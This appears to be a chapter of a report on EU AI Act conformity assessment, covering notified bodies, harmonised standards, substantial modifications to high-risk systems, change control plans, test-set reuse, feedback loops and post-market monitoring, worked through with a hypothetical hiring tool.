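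Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. The amendment makes clear that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself remove this option. But the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A toy maker with a perfect record on mechanical safety could not use the option today, because there are no such standards for the AI in its toy.

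### What a notified body may examine

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The provider must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. Most of the testing powers in Annex VII also apply to notified bodies that assess AI in regulated products.

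The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data it needs for its work, remotely if appropriate. It may demand further evidence or tests. If it is still not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

Suppose the provider of a face-recognition system reports that the system fails to recognise 2 percent of enrolled people. The notified body looks through the test data and finds hardly anyone over 70, so it orders a further test on 500 people of that age. The system fails to recognise 30 of them, or 6 percent, with a Wilson interval from 4.2 to 8.4 percent. The reported average is therefore too low for people over 70, which the notified body could not have seen from the summary in the test report.

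Running an independent test is harder, because the notified body needs cases the provider has never used. A small spot check has limited value even then. Take a provider that reports 95 percent accuracy for a system whose true accuracy is 90 percent:

| Fresh cases | The notified body objects at | Chance of objecting if accuracy really is 95% | Chance of objecting if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
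| 100 | 10 errors or more | 3% | 55% |
| 300 | 23 errors or more | 3% | 93% |

With 100 cases, the notified body would miss the exaggeration almost half the time. It needs several hundred fresh cases with reliable labels, and in medicine these are patients' records. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of notified bodies for medical devices, says the association's members need access to manufacturers' data and, if necessary, to independent, well-documented data sets for additional testing.

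The notified body can inspect the trained model and its parameters only when necessary, after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and made a reasoned request. The law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies. When a product runs on another company's language model, the provider may not have the parameters, so its contract with the supplier should cover what happens if a notified body asks for them.

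If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again, and the notified body has to explain what was wrong with the data. If the system passes, the notified body continues to audit the quality management system periodically. The body may enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may run additional tests during an audit.

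Notified bodies could still demand quite different amounts of evidence. According to the German engineering association VDE, the forthcoming standard prEN 18285 is meant to reduce this problem by setting out assessment phases and the types of evidence required for each part of the Act.

### The breast implant case

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017 under the old Medical Devices Directive, the Court of Justice considered when a body that has the power to investigate also has a duty to do so.

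Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in Germany in 2008. Their French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), turned out to have filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved material. Schmitt had hers removed and, because PIP was insolvent, sued its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, for 40,000 euros. TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. Schmitt argued that the auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

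The Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device may not meet the requirements must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also said that notified bodies are involved to protect patients, but left it to national law whether a patient can claim damages from one. The German Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

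The AI Act is stricter in one respect, since a notified body that is dissatisfied with the provider's tests must run its own where appropriate. But a body that finds the report convincing has no such duty, and a dishonest provider will try to make its report convincing. If a court follows *Schmitt*, much will depend on what counts as evidence of a problem. The University of Michigan's study of Epic's first sepsis model would surely qualify, but a single complaint from someone a camera failed to recognise might not.

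The Medical Device Regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, a rule EU lawmakers added in response to the PIP scandal. The rule covers AI in medical devices because that AI follows the procedure for medical devices. Annex VII of the AI Act mentions only "periodic" audits, so a face-recognition company may have advance notice of every audit.

### Certificates, declarations and the CE marking

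A provider that passes the Annex VII procedure receives a certificate for the technical documentation. The certificate identifies the system and gives the assessment's conclusions and any conditions. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, certificates last at most five years for AI in Annex I products and four years for Annex III systems. The notified body can extend a certificate after a reassessment. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. The provider can appeal.

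A face-recognition system might keep a valid certificate for four years while the cameras, the lighting and the people in front of them all change. The certificate records that a notified body found the documented system in conformity at the time of the assessment, not what the error rate will be in a particular railway station.

The hiring tool gets no certificate because no notified body has assessed it. Its provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which Article 47 requires for every high-risk system. In it, the provider states that the system meets the requirements and takes responsibility for that statement. The provider must keep the declaration available to national authorities for ten years. Because a false declaration exposes the provider to enforcement, the declaration has some value even though nobody else has checked it.

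The provider then adds the CE marking under Article 48, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking, which otherwise looks the same. A buyer who sees no number should assume that only the provider has examined the tests.

The marking also covers only what the assessment examined. Google's eye-disease system had the marking and still ran into trouble with photographs in the Thai clinics.

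### What a presumption of conformity presumes

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but it brings a legal advantage. Once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. They can still do so, for example by showing that a provider followed the standard on paper but mislabelled its test data.

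By October 2026, only one standard had got that far:

| Subject | Document | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Reference in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft out for comment in May 2026; not finished by October |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Still being drafted in January 2026; not finished by October |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Still in development in October 2026 |

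The Commission announced the reference to EN 18286 on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Once the other standards are drafted, the European standards bodies have to approve each text, and the Commission then reviews it against the Act before deciding whether to publish the reference. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft, in October 2025, to the Official Journal. If prEN 18228 took as long from May 2026, its reference would appear around May 2027. That would leave seven months before the first high-risk rules apply, and the accuracy standard has less time than that.

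EN 18286 is a management standard, so it concerns how a company organises its work. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page with a sample of the October 2025 draft, lists chapters on management responsibility, staff competence, suppliers, changes to systems and serious incidents. The draft's clause on verification and validation, the part closest to testing, takes up about one of its roughly 55 pages.

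Suppose two companies sell hiring tools and both follow the standard. Each has a written procedure that requires a senior manager to approve the pass mark before the test and forbids releasing a tool that fails. One manager approves a minimum recall of 85 percent, and the other approves 50 percent. Both companies may have a conforming management system, because a sound procedure can still lead to a pass mark that is too low. Neither can claim a presumption that its tool finds enough suitable applicants, so each has to justify its pass mark with its own evidence.

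There is some doubt about whether following EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the quality management article it was written to support. Article 40(1) grants high-risk systems the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, which are Articles 8 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, so on a literal reading the presumption does not cover it. However, the amended Article 40(2) also refers to a presumption of conformity with Section 3, so the lawmakers evidently thought one was possible. Authorities will probably accept that a provider with a properly applied EN 18286 system complies with Article 17, but the presumption does not extend to test performance on either reading.

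Buyers will also see certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Commission says the standard's goals and definitions don't match those of the quality management system that the Act requires, which is why it asked for a European standard. A hiring company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be well run, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

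Article 42 offers a few other presumptions. Providers can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements through a recognised EU cybersecurity certificate, as far as it covers them, or by meeting the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A system trained and tested on data from the setting where deployers will use it is presumed to meet Article 10(4). Article 10(4) requires little more than that, so a provider must show nearly everything it requires before the presumption applies.

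The Commission could also fill the gap itself by adopting common specifications under Article 41. It may do so if the standards bodies have missed their deadline and no reference to a harmonised standard is likely to be published within a reasonable period. They have already missed the deadline. Common specifications would give the same presumption of conformity as a standard, and a provider that did not follow them would have to show that its own solution was at least equivalent.

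### Who writes the standards

JTC 21, a technical committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the AI standards. Its experts come from industry, civil society and academia, and join through their national standards bodies. The Commission sends observers to the meetings, but they don't take part in the drafting.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman investigates poor administration in the EU institutions and cannot rewrite a standard or block its publication.

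The request matters for testing because a committee that writes "appropriate" metrics into a standard also decides how much an authority has to disprove. Deciding whether a 95 percent threshold refers to the observed score or the lower confidence bound would change which products can be sold. Job applicants have an interest in that choice, but are less likely than a software company to have an expert taking part. Publishing drafts, comments and the names of participants would at least let others see who had argued for the easier test, though it might also slow down work that is already late.

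Access to the finished standards is a related problem, because standards bodies sell them. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in a case about toy safety, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

### Finding enough assessors

A notified body can assess AI systems only within the scope of its designation, and member states have been slow to set up the necessary procedures. Under the July 2026 amendment, bodies already notified under the product laws in Section A of Annex I can also assess compliance with the AI requirements, provided their existing notification included checks on certain Article 31 criteria for independence, integrity and competence, including knowledge of the relevant AI technology. These bodies must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

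The amendment's recital describes this as a power for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out in January 2028, before the high-risk rules for products begin in August 2028. On that reading, existing bodies would have the power while manufacturers prepare but lose it just before the manufacturers need certificates. The article itself sets a deadline only for the application and doesn't say that the power ends. A body that has applied on time but is still waiting for a decision therefore has a reasonable argument that it can continue, but an authority should confirm this well before August 2028.

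To speed things up, an organisation can submit a single application under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for this.

The amendment also added a new Annex XIV, which lists codes that define what each notified body is competent to assess. Eleven codes refer to product laws, three to the biometric uses, and eight to technologies, such as systems that process text, systems that process images and video, or generative AI. A body that wants to assess face recognition in public places would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for images and video. There are no codes for hiring or credit scoring, since notified bodies don't assess those systems.

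Agentic AI appears in the last code, AIH 0401, which covers emerging technologies that the other codes leave out. An agent built on a language model also seems to fit the code for generative AI, so a careful notified body would apply for both. AIH 0401 covers who may assess an agent but not how to test one. It won't help with the hiring agents described in the previous section, because their providers use internal control. It will matter more for an agent inside a medical device, for example.

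### Should providers assess themselves?

One argument for internal control is that the provider knows its data and its design, while the established notified bodies mostly know about physical products. A body that is good at certifying lifts is not obviously qualified to judge whether a hiring tool treats career breaks fairly. The original Act gave this as a reason to limit outside assessment, at least at first.

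Cost is also a serious objection to wider outside checks. Labelling 1,000 fresh applications would take three assessors about 250 hours in total, which covers one independent test of the current version of one product. A large company can absorb this cost more easily than a firm with six employees. If there are too few notified bodies, providers will have to queue, and employers may keep using a worse tool for months while a better one awaits assessment.

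The provider has a conflict of interest. It earns money only if the system passes, and at every stage, from wording the purpose to reporting the results, it makes choices that outsiders would struggle to reconstruct. It can tilt the result without committing fraud, because a team that has spent two years on a product will tend to find the favourable choice reasonable. Rejected applicants bear the errors, but they are not the provider's customers and cannot take their business elsewhere.

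Outside assessment reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. Except where the Commission or an authority is in charge, the provider chooses the notified body and pays for its work, so a body known for being strict may lose clients. The PIP case also shows that a manufacturer can deceive a professional auditor for years. Independence helps more when the assessor can bring its own data than when it only checks that the file is complete.

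The shortage of assessors is a good reason not to send every Annex III system to a notified body in December 2027, but a weaker reason to leave the arrangement unchanged permanently. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Hiring and credit scoring would be sensible places to start, because a single product can affect many people who never chose it.

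A provider can voluntarily have someone outside the development team write the test plan, hold back a set of applications that the developers never see, and pay an independent laboratory to run the final test once. An employer can ask for these measures before it buys. Authorities could also repeat the tests of a few randomly chosen products each year. Providers would then have a strong reason to report their results honestly, because they might have to reproduce them in front of an official.

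### When a system complies and is still a risk

Even an honest and competent assessment establishes only that a system conforms to the Act. The European Commission's *Article 82* page covers high-risk systems that comply but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests.

A market surveillance authority must first evaluate the system under Article 79 and consult the national body that protects the relevant fundamental rights. If it finds the system complies but still presents a risk, it must require the provider or another responsible company to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk, and may set a deadline. The company has to correct every affected system it has made available anywhere in the EU. The member state immediately informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified.

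To act against a product, the authority must find more than the ordinary residual risk that Article 9(5) allows, since almost every product has some residual risk. EU product law treats a product as presenting a risk when the possible harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use.

The hiring tool could reach that point without breaking any rule. Suppose an improved version finds 90 percent of suitable applicants and passes in every group the provider listed, and most large employers in one region buy it. The suitable applicants it misses may then be unable to get an interview with any of those employers. The provider's test would not have shown this because it measured one decision at a time. Under Article 82, the authority could still require a remedy, such as having a recruiter read rejected applications in full, even though the provider's declaration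 was correct when signed.

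## Which changes require a new assessment

A conformity assessment describes a system as it was on one date. Afterwards, the provider may update the software, or the system may keep learning from the cases it processes. A deployer may change the settings or start using the system for another purpose. Conditions around the system may also change, even if the system itself does not.

The Act treats software updates and continued learning as changes to the system, but exempts some of them from a new assessment. A deployer's actions can also count as changes to the system, depending on what the provider assessed. Changes in the world do not count, however much they reduce the system's accuracy.

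### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the current deployer will remain the only user. In Article 3(23), the European Union defines this as a change that meets three conditions:

- It is a change to the AI system, and it happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
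- It affects the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

A change should count as one that "affects" compliance if the old evidence no longer holds, even if the system still meets the rules. Otherwise, providers would have to reassess only the systems that were bound to fail. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page supports this reading, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

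Read this way, the rule could apply to a great many updates. Schnurr interprets it using the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. Under the guide, a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk beyond the original risk assessment. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect. If the hiring tool gets a new screen for recruiters, for example, the provider may need another trial with recruiters but not another test of how the tool reads CVs.

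Planned changes can avoid reassessment in two ways. First, the definition of a substantial modification excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in its initial assessment. Second, under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this description to be detailed and to include the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

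Recital 128 describes continued learning as automatic adaptation. A tool that adjusts itself after every recruiter's decision fits that description, but one that engineers retrain and re-release each month may not. The provider of the second tool would then have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23). Those words don't require documentation, but a provider without a document from the time will struggle to prove what it foresaw. In both cases, the provider should meet the documentation standard in Annex IV.

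### Five events in the life of the hiring tool

| Event | Does the system change? | Is a new assessment necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining | Yes | No, if the provider planned it and the results stay within the plan; otherwise it depends on the effect |
| New cutoff for "suitable" | Yes | No, within the range the provider assessed; probably yes outside it |
| Supplier replaces the language model | Yes | Probably yes, unless the original assessment covered it |
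| Use for promotions | Unclear if only the use changes | Yes, if the provider adds promotions to the purpose; unclear if an employer acts alone |
| Changed labour market | No | No |

Retraining on fresh data of the same kind may shift performance between demographic groups, as Schnurr notes, so it is not always routine maintenance. Suppose retraining raises the tool's overall recall from 90 to 92 percent but lowers recall for people with career breaks from 82 to 76 percent, below the pass mark of 80. That version falls outside any sensible plan, and if the provider had no plan, the retraining has affected compliance. An unplanned retraining that leaves every result about the same could pass as maintenance, but the provider can only confirm that the results are about the same by running most of the tests that a new assessment would require.

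Moving from the strict cutoff to the lenient one raised recall from 55 to 90 percent, although the model and its training data stayed the same. If the provider lets employers adjust the cutoff, it should assess the whole permitted range. Lowering the cutoff can't reduce recall, so testing both ends of the range gives the limits for recall at every cutoff in between. Precision and the differences between groups can rise or fall as the cutoff changes, so the provider has to test them at several points. An employer that bypasses the limits on the cutoff may have made a substantial modification and taken on the provider's duties.

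When a supplier replaces the underlying model, the firm that sells the hiring tool remains responsible for the tool, even if the firm changed nothing itself. If a new operating system can require reassessment, a new model surely can too. The firm might plan for the replacement in advance, but "any later model from our supplier" is not a detailed description. A plan that names the successor and sets a fixed acceptance test is more likely to be enough, although no official text confirms that it would be.

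The firm should also compare the old and new models' results applicant by applicant. The Commission's Joint Research Centre discusses this kind of comparison as one way to measure how much a modified general-purpose model has changed, to help decide when it legally counts as a new model. The hiring firm has to answer a separate question, whether its own tool needs a new assessment, but it can use the same method.

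The tool's purpose statement excludes decisions about existing staff. If the provider starts to advertise the tool for deciding promotions, the intended purpose changes and the tool needs a new assessment, even if the software stays the same. Schnurr thinks a change from one use listed in Annex III to another can be presumed to be a substantial modification, but is less sure about an expansion within one use, such as from entry-level jobs to all jobs.

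The case is less clear when an employer decides on its own to use the tool for promotions. In Schnurr's example, the employer reconfigures the tool, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that analyses videos. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. But if an employer only uploads its employees' CVs, it is doubtful that it has made "a change to an AI system", which the definition of substantial modification requires. Article 25(1)(c), on changes of purpose, doesn't apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. On a literal reading, the employer has broken the instructions for use but has not become a provider, so nobody has to test the tool for promotions.

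The labour market might change because a large local employer closes and the number of applicants doubles, or because applicants start to write covering letters with a language model. The tool may then become much less accurate, but this does not trigger a new conformity assessment. The provider still has continuing duties on performance and risk management, and has to detect the decline through monitoring. Retraining the tool to restore its accuracy may require a new assessment, which gives a provider that wants to avoid one a reason not to retrain.

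An update to one system can also change the conditions in which another provider's system operates. Schnurr returns to the hospital where a ward alarm uses risk ratings from a separate system. The provider of the rating system recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm now receives ratings outside the range on which its own provider validated it, and may perform worse. Nobody has changed the alarm, and neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

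### Guidance still to come

Schnurr reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, in addition to the European Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25. He would like the guidelines on substantial modification to include criteria, a list of the layers at which changes occur (the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation), and examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. The EU's guidance on software in medical devices already has such examples and a flowchart.

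Schnurr also warns against a definition so broad that providers stop improving their systems. The perverse result for the labour market above makes this a fair concern. But a narrow definition allows a system to change greatly through many small updates. He suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial one.

### How to test a change before making it

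A planned change needs limits on what may change, a fixed procedure for making it, a test that each new version must pass, and a way back. For monthly retraining, the hiring tool's plan might read:

> Each month we may retrain the model on applications from the previous 12 months. We will not change the type of model, the languages, the kinds of job or the information the tool reads. Assessors who have not seen the tool's results will label the test applications. We will release a new version only if it finds at least 85 percent of suitable applicants overall and 80 percent in each listed group. We must also be 95 percent confident that the share it finds in each group is no more than 5 percentage points below the share found by the version we originally assessed. If a new version fails, we will keep using the current one. We can restore the previous version within one working day.

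The comparison with the original version guards against gradual decline. A tool that loses half a percentage point of recall each month would always look about as good as its predecessor, but after a year its recall would be six points lower.

Running both versions on the same applications makes this comparison more precise. Suppose the test includes 200 suitable people with career breaks, each version finds 160 of them, and the two disagree about 20 people, ten in each direction. The one-sided margin of error for the difference is:

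1.645 × √20 / 200 = 3.7 percentage points

The new version passes, because a fall of more than 3.7 points is unlikely. With a separate sample of 200 for each version, the margin would be 6.6 points and the same result would fail. Even with the paired test, about one in four new versions that are just as good as the original will fail by chance if the versions typically give different outputs for this many people.

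The provider can rehearse the plan before the first release. It could train the tool on data up to the end of 2025, then add the 2026 data one month at a time and run the acceptance test after each update. The provider can then see how many of the 12 practice updates pass and how far the results drift. It should also deliberately damage a version, such as by scrambling one month's labels, to check that the test rejects it.

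If the tool runs on another company's model, the provider can restore the old version only while the supplier keeps it available, so the contract should guarantee a period when both the old and new versions are available. Restoring the old version also doesn't help applicants whom the faulty version has already rejected. The provider should record which version handled each application so that employers can review those cases.

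Monthly testing is too infrequent for a system that learns after every case. Its provider could run the learning in a background copy and update the live version only when that copy passes, or set automatic limits on how much the live version may change between tests.

### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already authorises such plans for medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency proposed the idea in 2019 because changes to a device after release generally required another submission. A 2022 law then let manufacturers include a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply to sell a device.

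The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned modifications without a new submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

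King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of a separate FDA draft for devices in general, explains that the agency wants a plan to include only a few specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate. By that standard, a plan could reasonably include monthly retraining on the same kind of data, but not replacement by an unknown future model.

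Fibresolve, which helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the plan fixed the permitted modifications and the procedure for making them. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the system correctly clears). Its developers evaluated it on a locked test set that contained no patients from the training data, and checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for any subgroup they examined. The original targets and the comparison with the previous version guard against different failures, so a hiring tool should be checked against both.

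Few manufacturers have used the option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 (16.7 percent) of the 168 AI-enabled devices the FDA cleared or approved in 2024 had a plan, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. In a later study, Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers did without a plan, which they called a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The 2024 devices predate the current guidance, and some manufacturers may not intend to update their models often enough to need a plan. The count of plans also doesn't measure how many updates manufacturers have made under them, or how those updates performed.

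The United States and the EU differ mainly in who approves the plan. In the United States, a regulator examines it before the first update. Under the AI Act, a notified body would examine it for most medical devices, but the provider of a hiring tool uses internal control, so it approves its own plan and could set limits wide enough to cover almost any change.

### Reusing the test set

Labelling 1,000 fresh applications takes about 250 hours, so a provider with monthly updates will be tempted to reuse the same test set. The first result on that set is fair. After that, the developers know which adjustments raised the score and will keep them, including some that helped only by luck, so the tool gradually fits the test set instead of the task.

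An extreme example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take 1,000 test applications, half of them from suitable people, and 100 versions of a tool that all guess at random. Some will score a little above 50 percent and some a little below. Reverse every answer from the versions below 50 percent, then let all 100 versions vote on each application. With *k* versions and *n* applications, the expected score of the vote is approximately:

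Φ(√(2*k* / π*n*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the formula gives the vote an accuracy of about 60 percent on this test set, although it would still be right only half the time on new applications. A provider that tries five variants a month tests 100 in 20 months. Real developers select adjustments by their test scores, which lets luck raise the measured accuracy in the same way, even though they don't combine random guesses.

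Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *The reusable holdout* (2015), using data in which there was nothing to learn, and proposed a remedy in which the developers never see the test set. A program scores each version on both the training data and the test data. If the two scores differ by more than a threshold, it reports the test score with random noise added. Otherwise, it reports only the training score. The developers then learn very little about individual test cases, so the set stays useful for many more rounds.

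A provider could also have someone outside the development team hold the test set and report only "pass" or "fail". Each result can lead the developers to one of two next versions, so 12 monthly tests can produce at most 4,095 different versions. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a margin wide enough to cover all of them at once is only about 1.8 times as wide as the margin for a single version. The provider can set the pass mark to allow for the wider margin and replace part of the test set each month.

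### When the tool creates its own data

Fresh test cases don't help if their labels come from the tool's own decisions. An applicant the tool rejects gets no interview, so the employer's records never show that the person was suitable. If the provider retrains on those records, the tool learns from its own mistakes as though they were correct.

For systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

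Here is a simplified loop. The records list people as suitable only if the tool shortlisted them or a recruiter reinstated them. Each new version finds 90 percent of the kinds of people whom the records list as suitable, and none of the others. At first, the tool finds 75 percent of suitable applicants with career breaks, and recruiters reinstate a tenth of those it misses. If *r* is this month's recall for the group, next month's is:

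0.9 × [*r* + 0.1 × (1 − *r*)] = 0.81*r* + 0.09

Recall falls to 70 percent after one month and to about 50 percent after a year, then settles at 47 percent. If the provider tests each version against the same kind of records, it will measure a recall of 90 percent every time, and the tool will keep passing the acceptance test while missing more than a third of the people it used to find. If recruiters reinstated half of the missed applicants instead of a tenth, recall would rise to 82 percent.

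Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalised loops like this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ be a model and D(θ) the distribution of data that arises once people use it. When the developer retrains, it chooses the next model, θ<sub>*t*+1</sub>, to have the lowest average loss (a measure of error) on data from D(θ<sub>*t*</sub>), the distribution that the current model produced. They proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if:

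ε < γ/β

In this condition, ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss function curves, and β measures how smoothly it varies. If the data change too much in response, the models may never stabilize.

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might produce different data and do better on it. The hiring tool with a recall of 47 percent is stable, so more retraining would not change it. A provider therefore can't treat steady results as proof that the feedback loop is harmless.

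The provider needs some labels that don't depend on the tool. It could have assessors label a random sample of all applications each month, including those the tool rejected, and use some of these labels for training and the rest for testing. Trying the plan on old data won't reveal the problem, because the tool had no influence on those applications.

### Systems already on the market

The planning described so far applies to systems that have undergone a conformity assessment. Many systems will not have undergone one, because Article 111(2), as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), exempts systems released before the rules apply until their design changes significantly. For hiring tools, the rules apply from 2 December 2027.

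According to the European Commission's *Recital 177* page, a "significant change" is in substance the same as a substantial modification. But the recital includes changes in intended purpose, while Article 111(2) mentions only changes in design. If a provider starts selling an old CV-sorting tool for deciding promotions without altering the software, the tool would fall under the Act according to the recital, but arguably not according to the article.

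Planned changes to older tools are also difficult to classify. A substantial modification is one that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment, but an older tool never had an assessment, so its provider has no approved plan to rely on. The provider could argue that monthly retraining updates the model's parameters but does not change its design. An authority could reply that retraining changes who gets an interview, which is what matters to applicants. Neither the article nor the recitals settle the question.

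The exemption is reasonably meant to provide legal certainty and avoid disruption (Recital 177), since an employer shouldn't have to switch off a working system overnight. But it also gives providers a reason to release a tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028, and then to change it as little as possible. For example, the provider of an older tool that finds 70 percent of suitable applicants could raise this to 85 percent with a new model, but would then need a test plan, labelled data, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. If the provider leaves the tool unchanged, it avoids these costs and can keep selling the tool to new customers.

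Some providers won't be able to avoid an assessment for long. A tool built on another company's language model may lose its exemption when the supplier retires that model and the replacement changes the tool's design significantly. Employers may also prefer a tool that has passed an assessment, and anti-discrimination and data protection law apply to both old and new tools. But a firm that runs its own model for private employers has no deadline for getting its tool assessed.

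Systems intended for public authorities have a compliance deadline of 2 August 2030, even if their design never changes. The hiring tool's purpose statement refers to "employers in the EU", which would naturally include a city council. To avoid the deadline, the provider could exclude public employers from the stated purpose, but it would then have to stop marketing the tool to them.

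## What monitoring after release can detect

Once a high-risk system is in use, the Act relies mainly on its provider and deployers to notice when it starts to fail. How soon they notice depends on how many results they can compare with a known right answer, and in hiring and lending they may be able to check very few results this way.

### Who sees what

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so providers of other systems decide what to record. For the hiring tool, a useful entry would include the application, the model version, the result with its reasons, and whether a recruiter overruled it. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at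 least six months.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of its instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If an employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the tool.

Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system. The Act defines this as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from use, so it can identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The provider must actively gather performance data and evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Article 72 mentions deployers as a possible source of data but doesn't oblige them to send any particular figures, so the provider should require the figures it needs in its sales contract.

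| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Logs it controls, complaints, data its customers send | What happened to applicants afterwards |
| Employer | Its own applicants, recruiters' corrections, the work of people it hired | Other employers' results, how rejected applicants would have performed |
| Authority | Serious incident reports, complaints, documents it requests | Routine performance |
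| Applicant | Their own result | Whether the tool treated similar people differently |

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan. In July 2026, the European Union replaced that requirement with guidance that includes a voluntary template. The Commission must publish the guidance by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Lawmakers wanted to give providers more freedom to suit the plan to their own organisation. That is sensible, since a hiring tool and a surgical robot need different plans, but authorities will find it harder to compare providers.

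The EU AI Act still requires the monitoring plan itself. In the United States, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, discussed in *From Bench to Bedside*, says that manufacturers of AI devices "should have" a plan for monitoring performance.

It is not entirely clear when these duties begin. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, with a general start date of 2 August 2026. But Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk, so until it applies, providers have nothing to monitor under Article 72. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for incident reporting, in line with the other high-risk duties.

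### When a failure becomes a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the member state where it happened, within 15 days of when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which harms people in several member states. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

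The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that retrains its tool every month therefore needs to keep the faulty version and its data.

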